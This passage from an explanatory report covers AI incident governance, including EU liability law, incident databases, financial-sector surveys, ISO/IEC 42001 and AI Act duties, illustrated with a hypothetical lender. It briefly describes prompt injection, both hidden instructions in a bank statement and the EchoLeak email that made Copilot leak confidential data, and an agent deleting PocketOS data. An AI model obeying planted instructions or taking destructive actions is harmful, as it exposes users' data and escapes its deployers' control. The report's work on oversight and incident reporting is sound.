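The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether run on a customer's device or over the internet. An injured person has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that arise later from their own updates, from learning that remains under their control, or from their failure to provide necessary security updates.

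The directive also makes these cases easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume that its product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability towards the injured person.

This closes part of Matthias's gap, because a manufacturer can be liable for an error that it could not have predicted in detail. But it may still escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless the country has removed that defence.

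The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, property damage and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or damage to reputation. The same harms in the EU in 2027 would therefore mostly fall outside it, because Moffatt lost money on a fare, the Munich publisher's reputation suffered, and PocketOS is a business. The directive will help a patient injured by faulty diagnostic software much more than a borrower whose credit record suffers from bad advice.

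### Law, records and warnings

Larkfield's borrower, who skipped a payment on the assistant's advice, could probably still identify someone to sue, because Larkfield is responsible for the information on its website under the reasoning in *Moffatt*. It is harder to hold someone liable where courts disagree about whose statement an AI summary is, or where the compensation rules don't cover the loss.

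Even with a good legal claim, the borrower has to prove what the assistant wrote. Moffatt had a screenshot, but Larkfield would need more to recover money from its vendor, because it would have to show whether the error came from the model, the vendor's instructions or an outdated help page. Ordinary software should keep the record, because the agent's own account is not enough. In at least 20% of the harmful trials that Kaya and colleagues ran, the agent left no usable account of the damage, mostly because it ran out of turns before it could report.

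The government went ahead with Robodebt despite legal advice against it. At Railway, a support employee could explain why the API was dangerous, but the company changed it only after the PocketOS deletion became public. Both organisations had a gap between the people who knew about a problem and the people who could fix it. Larkfield can look for such a gap before anyone is harmed by finding out who reads complaints about the assistant and whether that person can get it switched off.

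## Incident collections and surveys of organisations

Few AI failures are documented as fully as the PocketOS deletion, where both the customer and the hosting company published long accounts. For most others, researchers have to rely on public collections of short incident reports or on surveys in which organisations describe their own practice.

### How the collections gather cases

Users submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, which academic, industrial and non-profit groups maintain together. Editors approve the reports and decide by hand which incident each one belongs to. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tried to automate part of this work, using 3,805 reports on 815 incidents. In one incident, a machine in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent and sent 24 workers to hospital. One report calls the machine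 a robot and another calls it an automated machine, so it isn't obvious that AI played any part.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that draws on news media around the world and updates in near real time. As Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, the OECD defines an incident more narrowly than the AI Incident Database, which accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. The OECD requires actual harm, meaning injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or certain legal duties, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Its monitor also tracks hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to such harm.

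Suppose a hidden instruction in a bank statement makes Larkfield's assistant request another customer's file, and the access controls block the request. The AI Incident Database could list this as a near harm, while the OECD would class it as a hazard at most. But neither would have a record of it unless Larkfield told somebody.

Counting incidents also requires judgement. If Larkfield's credit model wrongly refuses 400 people for the same reason, an editor could reasonably record one incident or 400. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such cases among the unresolved questions.

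### How organisations respond in public

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, studied responses to AI incidents. They took 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database, 7,027 from the OECD monitor and 1,478 from AIAAIC, another public collection, with one news article for each entry. They used GPT-5-mini, a language model, to extract the steps taken in response. It found none in 2,803 articles, and a formatting fault removed nine more, which left 6,893 entries.

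The same model then sorted the responses into eight categories. Four came from an existing list of recommended safety measures: governance, technical safeguards, operating procedures and transparency. The researchers added four more for responses that the list didn't cover well: restricting the system, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and avoidance or denial. The categories contain 32 narrower labels, and an entry could receive up to five. The table gives the lowest and highest shares among the three collections:

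| Response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 34–45% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30–43% |
| Reporting of the incident | 29–42% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of the system | 20–25% |
| Compensation or other financial and market measures | 13–16% |
| Avoidance or denial | 3–4% |

Investigation was the most common of the 32 labels in all three collections. But the labels record what articles reported, and a company that promised an investigation counts the same as one that finished it. The low figure for denial is probably misleading too, because articles are rarely written about a company staying silent.

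To check the sorting, two people independently labelled 300 entries. Popchanovska and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the number of labels both people chose by the number at least one of them chose. If one person picks "investigation" and "lawsuit" and the other picks those two plus "compensation", the result is 2/3. Over all 300 entries it was 931/1,417, or 0.66, and they chose exactly the same labels for only 81 entries. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.76, a level researchers usually call substantial.

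The model agreed with each person somewhat more than the two people agreed with each other. But all three saw only the names of the labels, without definitions, so the test shows that they read the names alike and can't show that the labels are right. One entry, about ChatGPT falsely claiming that a Norwegian man killed two of his sons, got a label for restricting the system, but the restriction in the article concerned Apple's news summaries.

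### Why the collections can't give failure rates

The number of incidents in a collection depends on at least three things:

reported incidents = uses of AI × failure rate × share of failures that become public

An incident collection records only the number of reported failures. If people use chatbots twice as much and journalists become three times as likely to report a chatbot's mistake, that number rises sixfold even though the chatbots are no less reliable. Nobody has a count of all AI systems in use, or of the decisions each one makes, so an analyst can't calculate the failure rate from the reports.

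The share of failures that becomes public also varies widely. In a promotional video, Google's chatbot Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The mistake hurt nobody directly, but it entered the AI Incident Database after Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value. A wrongly refused loan directly harms the applicant but would almost never make the news. For similar reasons, Popchanovska and colleagues expect lawsuits and fines to be overrepresented and repairs inside a company to be underrepresented.

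Combining collections doesn't solve this. The Air Canada chatbot case appears in all three, and the researchers did not remove duplicates. The size of a collection isn't very informative either. The OECD monitor supplied nearly six times as many entries as the AI Incident Database, but GPT-5-mini found no response to an AI incident in 35% of the monitor's entries, compared with 5% of the database's. Some of those articles may not describe an AI incident.

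Data drift is especially likely to be missing from incident collections. If defaults in Larkfield's medium-risk band rise gradually from 5% to 12%, the failure has no single date and no customer has an obvious complaint. Larkfield's accountants may notice the loss, but they have no reason to tell the press.

A collection of incidents can still prove that a type of failure happens, and a developer can turn its cases into tests. But a fall in the number of recorded incidents is poor evidence that systems have become safer.

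### What an investigator needs

Without detailed records, very different failures can look alike. Ezell and colleagues mention two crashes of the same self-driving vehicle, one linked to unexpected braking and the other to a misread stop sign. A database could easily classify both as injury collisions caused by unfamiliar conditions, although they would need different fixes.

For incidents with AI agents, they recommend that developers and deployers keep three kinds of records. Sidhu and colleagues add records of the organisation's own decisions. If Larkfield's assistant has told a borrower that skipping a payment does no harm, an investigator would want:

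- Activity logs: the borrower's question, any help page the assistant read, its answer, and the time of each step.
- System documents: the exact model version and settings, the vendor's instructions to the model, and a log of recent changes to any of them.
- Tool information: which records and programs the assistant could use, what it requested from them, and any errors that came back.
- Organisational records: who approved the assistant, which weaknesses they knew about, and who was supposed to receive complaints.

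With these, the investigator could check whether the help page was wrong, whether the model misread a correct page, or whether an update the week before had changed its answers. The last possibility is hard to test without the old version, so Ezell and colleagues want developers to give investigators secure access to the model and software that were running at the time, at least after serious incidents.

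Incident reports usually leave out a lot of detail. In the case of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public advisories describe the attack. But they don't show whether Copilot failed to detect that the instructions were hostile or detected this and followed them anyway, so outsiders can't judge whether the fix deals with the cause.

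Providers also delete logs after a set period. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if they broke its usage rules. Some business customers could arrange for providers to store nothing. If a borrower discovered a damaged credit file after three months, the standard period would have passed, so Larkfield should keep its own copy of the logs. To protect customers' privacy, Ezell and colleagues suggest that the company keep logs for a limited time by default and extend it when there is an incident or an agent does riskier work.

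Sidhu and colleagues propose a report form that people can fill in before they know all the facts. The reporter marks each date as known, estimated or unknown, describes what the system did separately from why it might have done it, and adds details in later reports. This seems sensible, because reporters who have to give a cause on the first day will mostly guess. They also point out that AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses, which other high-risk fields collect routinely.

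### What financial firms say about themselves

Surveys can reach failures and weaknesses that never became news. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers and markets, have surveyed firms about AI four times. The last three surveys give these figures:

| Year | Firms that answered | AI from outside suppliers |
|---|---|---|
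| 2022 | 71 of the 168 asked | 17% of all uses |
| 2024 | 118 | A third of all uses |
| 2026 | About 100 | 53% of the most important systems |

Dependence on suppliers rose from 2022 to 2024, and the figures for those years are comparable because both cover every use. The 2026 figure covers only the systems that matter most to each firm, so comparing it with the earlier ones doesn't establish that dependence has tripled.

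The Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* reports a response rate of 42% in 2022. The rate was 70% among the 73 firms that the Bank approached, mostly banks and other firms that both regulators supervise. That leaves 20 replies from the 95 firms that the FCA approached, or 21%. A consumer lender like Larkfield would normally belong to this second group, so the results are weaker evidence about lenders of its kind. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the 2026 survey was voluntary and open to all firms. The FCA regulates tens of thousands of firms. The hundred or so that finished the questionnaire may include some of the largest, but they are probably also more interested in AI than the rest.

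In 2024, nearly half of the firms using AI said they had only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. The 2026 figure of 24% for in-depth understanding covers only the AI systems that firms had bought, so it doesn't show a decline. In both cases, firms rated their own understanding. Asking when somebody last compared a model's predictions with what happened, or who has the authority to switch it off, would be more informative because a regulator could check the answers.

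The 2026 survey also covered AI agents. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) reports that 80% of firms had deployed them but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. A faulty update at one of them could therefore affect many firms at once.

The best recent British evidence on monitoring and named responsibility is the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), which collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervisory work, its contact with industry and firms' trials in its AI Lab. A media alert carried in Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026) summarises the findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. Supervisors can ask follow-up questions, which isn't possible with a questionnaire, but chosen examples don't show how many firms have each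 problem.

Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* reports that a global survey of the financial sector found significant, unresolved friction between firms and their vendors over accountability, even though regulators hold the firms responsible.

### What providers and engineers report

Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers. Eight explicitly offered rewards for finding flaws, and six described a channel for reporting problems. Only two, Microsoft and NVIDIA, described ways to help trace or monitor AI after it reaches other companies' products. A company may do more or less than its framework states.

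Researchers can test such claims against internal incident records. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. A deployer that removed its complaints line because it had good dashboards would risk missing many problems. Monitors probably miss a larger share than this, since the analysis could include only incidents that a person or a monitor had noticed.

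A participant in the NIST workshops pointed out that detection is only part of the difficulty. Iyer argues that teams running agents often have no named owner for problems that arise where one team's output becomes another's input. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from modelled teams and a handful of public incidents, so it can't establish how many real teams lack an owner.

### Which failures each source reveals

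Neither the collections nor the surveys sort their material into the six failures, so this comparison is a judgement and not a count:

| Failure | Incident collections | Surveys and supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Data drift | Mostly missing | Visible as weak monitoring |
| Prompt exploitation | Visible when researchers publish an attack | Visible as a general security concern |
| Misuse of personal data | Visible after leaks and regulators' decisions | Firms may name the risk but not their own cases |
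| Group disparity | Visible once outsiders compare groups | Firms may not have measured it, or may not say so |
| Unexplained adverse decision | Visible mainly through lawsuits | Visible indirectly, as partial understanding |
| Accountability gap | Visible as a dispute after harm | Visible as friction with suppliers before harm |

The differences depend on who knows about a failure and what they gain by reporting it. A firm can admit to weak monitoring with little risk, because many of its competitors have the same problem and nobody can sue over a general answer. Admitting that its model refuses reliable borrowers from one ethnic group more often than those from others could bring a lawsuit, so that information usually comes from journalists, researchers or the people affected. Outsiders can't report drift because they have neither the model's predictions nor the later outcomes.

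Some failures, such as refusing a loan to an applicant who would have repaid it, are missing from both incident collections and surveys because neither the lender nor the applicant can establish that a mistake occurred.

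## AI management systems and the evidence for them

Larkfield could measure its wrong refusals by approving a random sample of the applicants its model rejects. People at the company would have to authorise this, read the results and act on them, even if the model were much better.

### The management argument and its rivals

Every system in use makes some mistakes. The harm they cause depends on how often they occur and how long they continue:

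harm = errors per day × days until someone stops them × harm per error

Suppose Larkfield's assistant gives five customers a day bad advice about missed payments, and nobody notices for 60 days, so 300 customers are affected. A model with half the error rate would reduce that number to 150. If an employee read the complaints every week and could switch the feature off, the errors might last ten days and affect 50 customers. Doing both would reduce the number to 25.

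The argument that these are management failures as well as model failures is mostly about how long it takes to stop the errors. Stopping them sooner requires someone to decide in advance how many errors are too many, someone to watch for them, someone with the power to stop the system, and a way for complaints to reach a person who can act. A provider can't supply all this with the model, because these arrangements depend on the deployer's customers, staff and tolerance for loss. Epic's sepsis model, for example, needed a different alert threshold in each health system.

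A rival view is that better models will remove most failures, so organisations should spend money on upgrades instead of committees and logs. Some newer models resist prompt injection much better than their predecessors, which supports this view. For Larkfield, moving its assistant to a newer model may well be the cheapest improvement.

Better models would not prevent some failures. More accurate predictions would not have made the Dutch tax authority's use of nationality data lawful, or made healthcare costs a good measure of medical need. Companies also give better models more work, which can increase the total number of errors. If the error rate halves and the number of decisions triples, the number of errors rises by half. Someone also has to test each upgrade for new errors.

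Raji, Kumar and colleagues make a more radical objection in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022). They argue that people debating AI policy tend to assume that the systems work and discuss whether they are fair or well governed, when many don't work. Some products attempt an impossible task, such as telling from a face whether someone is a criminal. Others have engineering faults, break down after release, or never had the abilities that the vendor advertised. A company could give a criminal-face detector an owner, an error threshold and a complaints line, but it still wouldn't work, and the paperwork might even make it look respectable.

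EU law reflects part of this argument. The AI Act prohibits some uses outright. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added another prohibition, which has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A general image generator remains legal if its provider has taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it from producing such images.

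Even when the law allows an AI system, someone in the organisation must be able to reject it, as an alderman did when careful testing could not show that Amsterdam's Smart Check was fair. A management system that allows projects to be approved with conditions but never rejected doesn't address Raji and colleagues' criticism.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, was the first international standard for AI management that auditors can certify organizations against. It is voluntary, but customers can insist on it. In *ISO 42001*, Sigman (2025), who works for the audit firm Schellman, says that Microsoft requires the certificate from suppliers with high-risk uses of AI.

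The standard has the same structure as ISO's older standards for quality and information security, as Dhiman (2026) explains in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which form a cycle:

| Step | Clauses | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 4–7 | Chooses which activities the system covers, assigns roles, assesses risks, sets objectives, trains staff |
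| Do | 8 | Carries out the plans and repeats the assessments when circumstances change |
| Check | 9 | Measures results, audits itself and reports to top management |
| Correct | 10 | Fixes problems, deals with their causes and improves the system |

The planning steps include a risk assessment, which considers what could stop the organisation from meeting its objectives, and an impact assessment, which considers what the AI could do to individuals, groups or society. A wrong refusal might cost Larkfield £200 in lost interest and leave the applicant without a car they need for work. If Larkfield only assessed risks to its profits, it would probably rank wrong refusals near the bottom.

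An annex adds 38 controls in nine groups: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for the people concerned, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers. An organisation may leave out a control if it justifies the omission in writing. Another annex lists sources of risk, including model drift and lack of explainability.

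The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate or specify which measure of fairness to use. Dhiman notes that it leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law. Larkfield therefore has to decide for itself what to measure, where to set the limits and when to act.

The certification audit has two stages. According to Sigman, auditors spend a day or two in Stage 1 checking whether the organisation's policies and documents are ready. NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, also uses this stage to check management's commitment and which activities the certificate will cover. In Stage 2, which usually takes one to three weeks, auditors interview staff and collect evidence that the controls operate in practice. The certificate lasts three years. Auditors check a sample of the controls in shorter audits in the second and third years, and renewal requires a full audit.

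The value of the certificate also depends on who issues it. To become accredited, a certification body must let an accreditation body observe it conducting an audit and review its procedures and its auditors' competence. Unaccredited bodies also issue certificates, and Sigman recalls that one organisation announced its certification before the final standard was published.

### Six controls at Larkfield

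Suppose that Larkfield lends in the EU and adopts the standard. It could set up its controls like this:

| Failure | Control | Owner | Trigger | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data drift | Compare predicted and actual defaults in each score band | Head of credit risk | More than 8% of a month's medium-risk loans default | Forecasts, outcomes and the repair chosen |
| Prompt exploitation | Software gives the assistant only the logged-in customer's records | Head of security | The assistant requests anything else | The request and the text that led to it |
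| Misuse of personal data | No new use of customer data without approval | Head of data | Someone proposes a new use, or the vendor changes its terms | Purpose, legal basis and decision |
| Group disparity | Compare wrongful refusals between groups, using a random sample of approvals | Head of lending | The gap exceeds a limit set in advance | Chosen measure, reasons for it and results |
| Unexplained adverse decision | Officer checks the model's reasons against the applicant's documents | Head of loan operations | The officer can't defend a reason | Model version, reasons and the officer's note |
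| Accountability gap | One manager receives all AI complaints and can switch off the assistant | Chief operating officer | A customer reports a loss | Conversation, versions in use and who decided what |

Larkfield makes about 300 medium-risk loans a month and expects 5% of them, or 15, to default. The drift alarm goes off if more than 24 (8%) default. If the true rate is still 5%, chance alone will set it off for about 1 in 100 monthly batches of loans. If the rate has risen to 12%, the alarm will go off about 98% of the time. A limit of 16 defaults would catch smaller increases but would raise a false alarm in about a third of months. Larkfield should also track first missed payments as an earlier warning.

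Each trigger should also have a response that takes effect unless somebody overrides it. For example, when loan defaults in the medium band exceed the limit, Larkfield could send new applications in that band to its loan officers until the head of credit risk chooses a fix. Without such a response, a busy manager can leave the alarm unanswered for months without formally deciding anything.

A proposal to use personal data triggers a review, because an improper use can run without ever producing an error. If an analyst asks to add customers' chat messages to the credit model, the head of data consults the privacy officer and records the answer, even if it is a refusal, because someone else will probably have the same idea two years later.

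Larkfield needs to know each applicant's ethnic group to measure disparities between groups, but privacy law tightly restricts such data. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act now let deployers of high-risk systems use this data to detect and correct bias when doing so is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. Larkfield would have to restrict access to the data, keep it from outsiders, delete it afterwards and record why it was needed. The amendments permit this use but don't require Larkfield to look for bias. If the sample is too small to show whether there is a gap, the head of lending should extend it.

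An officer who can't defend a reason for a refusal should hold the letter and pass the file to a senior colleague, who decides without the score.

When a borrower reports that the assistant's advice cost them money, the chief operating officer should first correct the credit file and pay what Larkfield owes, and can argue with the vendor later. Larkfield should save the conversation immediately, before the provider deletes its copy.

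### What a certificate does not prove

An auditor could check that Larkfield set a limit on defaults, measured them each month and responded when they exceeded the limit. The auditor would not normally test whether the credit model makes good decisions. If Larkfield had set the limit at 30%, the auditor might question its reasons, but no clause would forbid a limit that high.

In *CEDAR-42001*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) divided clauses 4 to 10 into 159 audit questions and applied them to an invented fleet of autonomous vehicles. They also scored each practice on whether staff could trace it, carried it out consistently, monitored it, improved it and coordinated it across the system. They found that 89.9% of the audit entries conformed to the standard, but only 34.3% of those reached high assurance. Other reasonable definitions of high assurance gave between 22.4% and 46.2%. The researchers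 invented the audit results too, so these figures illustrate how a company could pass nearly every question with fairly weak practices, but can't show how real certified companies perform.

The certificate covers only the activities that the organisation puts forward. Larkfield could leave the assistant out, certify only the management of its credit model, and still display the same logo on its website. An audit also can't cover a model update that arrives the following week, but it can check whether Larkfield has a procedure for testing updates.

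*CORTEX* (2025) points out that the standard also lacks a technical classification of AI failures and a way to score how exposed a particular system is. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) adds that certification does not automatically mean compliance with the AI Act. Sigman says the same, even though his firm sells the audits.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act makes some of this management compulsory for high-risk systems such as credit scoring. The main duties, with their dates after the European Union's 2026 amendments, are:

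| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system (Article 17) | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight, monitoring, suspension and logs (Article 26) | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Plan for monitoring the system in use (Article 72) | Provider | Formally 2 August 2026 |
| Reports of serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider | Formally 2 August 2026 |

For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the first two dates are both 2 August 2028. Articles 72 and 73 and the right to an explanation in Article 86 will probably have little effect on lenders until December 2027.

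Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires a provider's quality management system to include risk management, monitoring after release, incident reporting, record-keeping and an accountability framework that sets out who is responsible for what, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. These requirements overlap heavily with ISO/IEC 42001, but the Act applies to each high-risk system, while the standard applies to how an organisation works.

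The Act is also more definite than ISO/IEC 42001 about when to stop using a system. Under the standard, Larkfield would write its own rule. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer that has reason to think normal use of the system presents a risk, as the Act defines it, must suspend the system and promptly inform the supplier and the authorities. It must also report any serious incident to them immediately. Deployers must give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.

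Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That is too short for Larkfield, whose loans can take a year to default. If it kept the logs for only six months, it would delete them before it knew which decisions were wrong. Under partly separate rules, financial institutions keep the logs with their other regulatory records and fulfil the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial law.

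Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A pattern of refusals that unlawfully discriminates could therefore qualify, but a single mistaken refusal probably would not. The Commission consulted the public on draft guidance in September 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's 2026 timeline still lists the final version as unpublished. Guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, is due by 2 September 2027.

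The 2026 amendments also exempt high-risk systems that are already in use when the new rules begin, unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make theirs comply. The exemption gives a private lender a reason to keep an ageing model when it ought to replace it. Lenders and regulators may well disagree about whether retraining a model on recent loans counts as a significant change.

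Another amendment weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

A European standard may eventually make it easier to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. The law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes prEN 18286, a draft that turns Article 17 of the Act into requirements a company can audit. Once the EU has adopted the standard and cited it in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it will be legally presumed to meet the duties it covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a provider that presumption. The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because standards like this one were delayed.

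Larkfield would have both the provider's and the deployer's duties for its credit model. Its assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, so none of these four duties would apply to it, even though three of Larkfield's six example failures involve the assistant.

### Direct evidence on ISO/IEC 42001

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of AI failures in organisations with and without ISO/IEC 42001. *CORTEX* cites two studies, one in logistics and one in clinical settings, that report greater resilience, a better reputation and more trust from customers after organisations adopted the standard. Reputation and trust can improve without any change in how often the AI fails.

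The case report *TVS Sidekick* (Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the logistics company TVS Supply Chain Solutions in the UK worked towards the ISO/IEC 42001 standard for an assistant that answers employees' questions from company documents. The company already had formal systems for information security, quality and workplace safety, and it compared their requirements with those of the standard. Most of the work needed was on AI risks, monitoring and continual improvement.

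The assistant's monitoring system tracked messages, users, response times and messages per session. The company described these figures as a starting point for later measures of performance and safety. The figures can show whether employees use the assistant and how quickly it responds, but not whether its answers are correct.

Even a good comparison could mislead, because certified companies may notice more of their failures. Suppose an uncertified company has 100 failures a year and notices 30% of them, while a certified one has 60 and notices 80%. The uncertified company will record 30 failures and the certified one 48, so the company with fewer failures will look worse. Researchers would need to test both companies in the same way, for instance by planting known errors, or count harms that outsiders record.

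### Evidence from workplace safety

Workplace safety offers better data, because injuries are easier to count and companies have certified their safety management for decades. OHSAS 18001 was the main international standard until ISO 45001 replaced it. Like ISO/IEC 42001, both require certain processes but don't prescribe a result.

In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government injury data from individual workplaces. They matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how the two groups changed over time. They estimated a 20% reduction in injury and illness cases at certified workplaces, relative to the uncertified ones. For example, if uncertified workplaces went from 50 cases a year to 45, a 20% reduction would mean that similar certified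 ones went from 50 to 36. The estimated reduction was 24% for cases in which the employee had to change jobs or restrict their work.

The researchers also found that workplaces seeking certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. A simple comparison would therefore have overstated the standard's effect, and their method removes much of that error. But it can't rule out that some workplaces got a new manager who cared about safety, sought the certificate and would have reduced injuries even without it.

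A Spanish study found much less. In *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019) used a government survey of 5,147 firms, of which 1,898 had certificates:

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant in this simple comparison. After adjustment for industry and size, certified firms had slightly fewer minor accidents, but these factors together explained less than 5% of the variation between firms.

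The figure for deaths is weak evidence that certification does harm. Only extraction and manufacturing showed a significant difference, and the survey included about 170 certified firms in that industry. If the researchers averaged the firms' individual rates, as they seem to have done, one death in a firm with three employees would account for nearly all of that industry's figure.

Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suggest that many firms adopt the standard for their image and change little in their daily work. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how firms used the standard. They also found that certificates were more common in industries with more accidents, while the US study found them more common in safer workplaces. Both findings can be true if firms in dangerous industries seek certification more often and the safer firms within each industry get it.

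The US study deserves more weight because it follows workplaces over time, while the Spanish survey compares different firms at one moment. The Spanish rates for minor and serious accidents agree in direction with the US result. Together, the studies suggest that a certified management system can reduce harm, at least in workplaces that use it seriously.

The 20% figure is not a reliable guide to the effect of ISO/IEC 42001. An injured worker knows about the injury, and the employer controls the machine that caused it, but a refused borrower may never learn that the model was wrong. An outside provider can also change the model, and attackers adapt to new defences. The result probably transfers best to failures that resemble workplace accidents, such as employees pasting customer records into public tools or developers leaving powerful access tokens in shared files, because the hazard is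 familiar and routine checks can find it. It transfers worst to group disparities and drift in organisations that have never measured them, because such an organisation could follow its procedures and still not know there was a problem to correct.

### New York City's hiring-audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, provides evidence about AI itself. It requires employers that use an automated tool to select candidates to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit calculates each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

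Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do this, and one that says its recruiters always make the final choice may consider itself exempt. An employer with an embarrassing audit result also has a reason to decide it is exempt. Outsiders can't distinguish an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

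New York City did little to check whether companies complied. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

These results concern AI, but they measure only whether employers published audits, not whether hiring became fairer. They also come from a law with weak checks, so they are weak evidence about companies that invite auditors in. They are more relevant to the AI Act, which lets some providers exempt a system on the high-risk list by concluding that it poses no significant risk. Unlike New York's employers, those providers must document the assessment and enter the system in an EU database, although the 2026 amendments shortened the entry. Regulators will at least have a list of exempted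 systems to check, if they have the staff.
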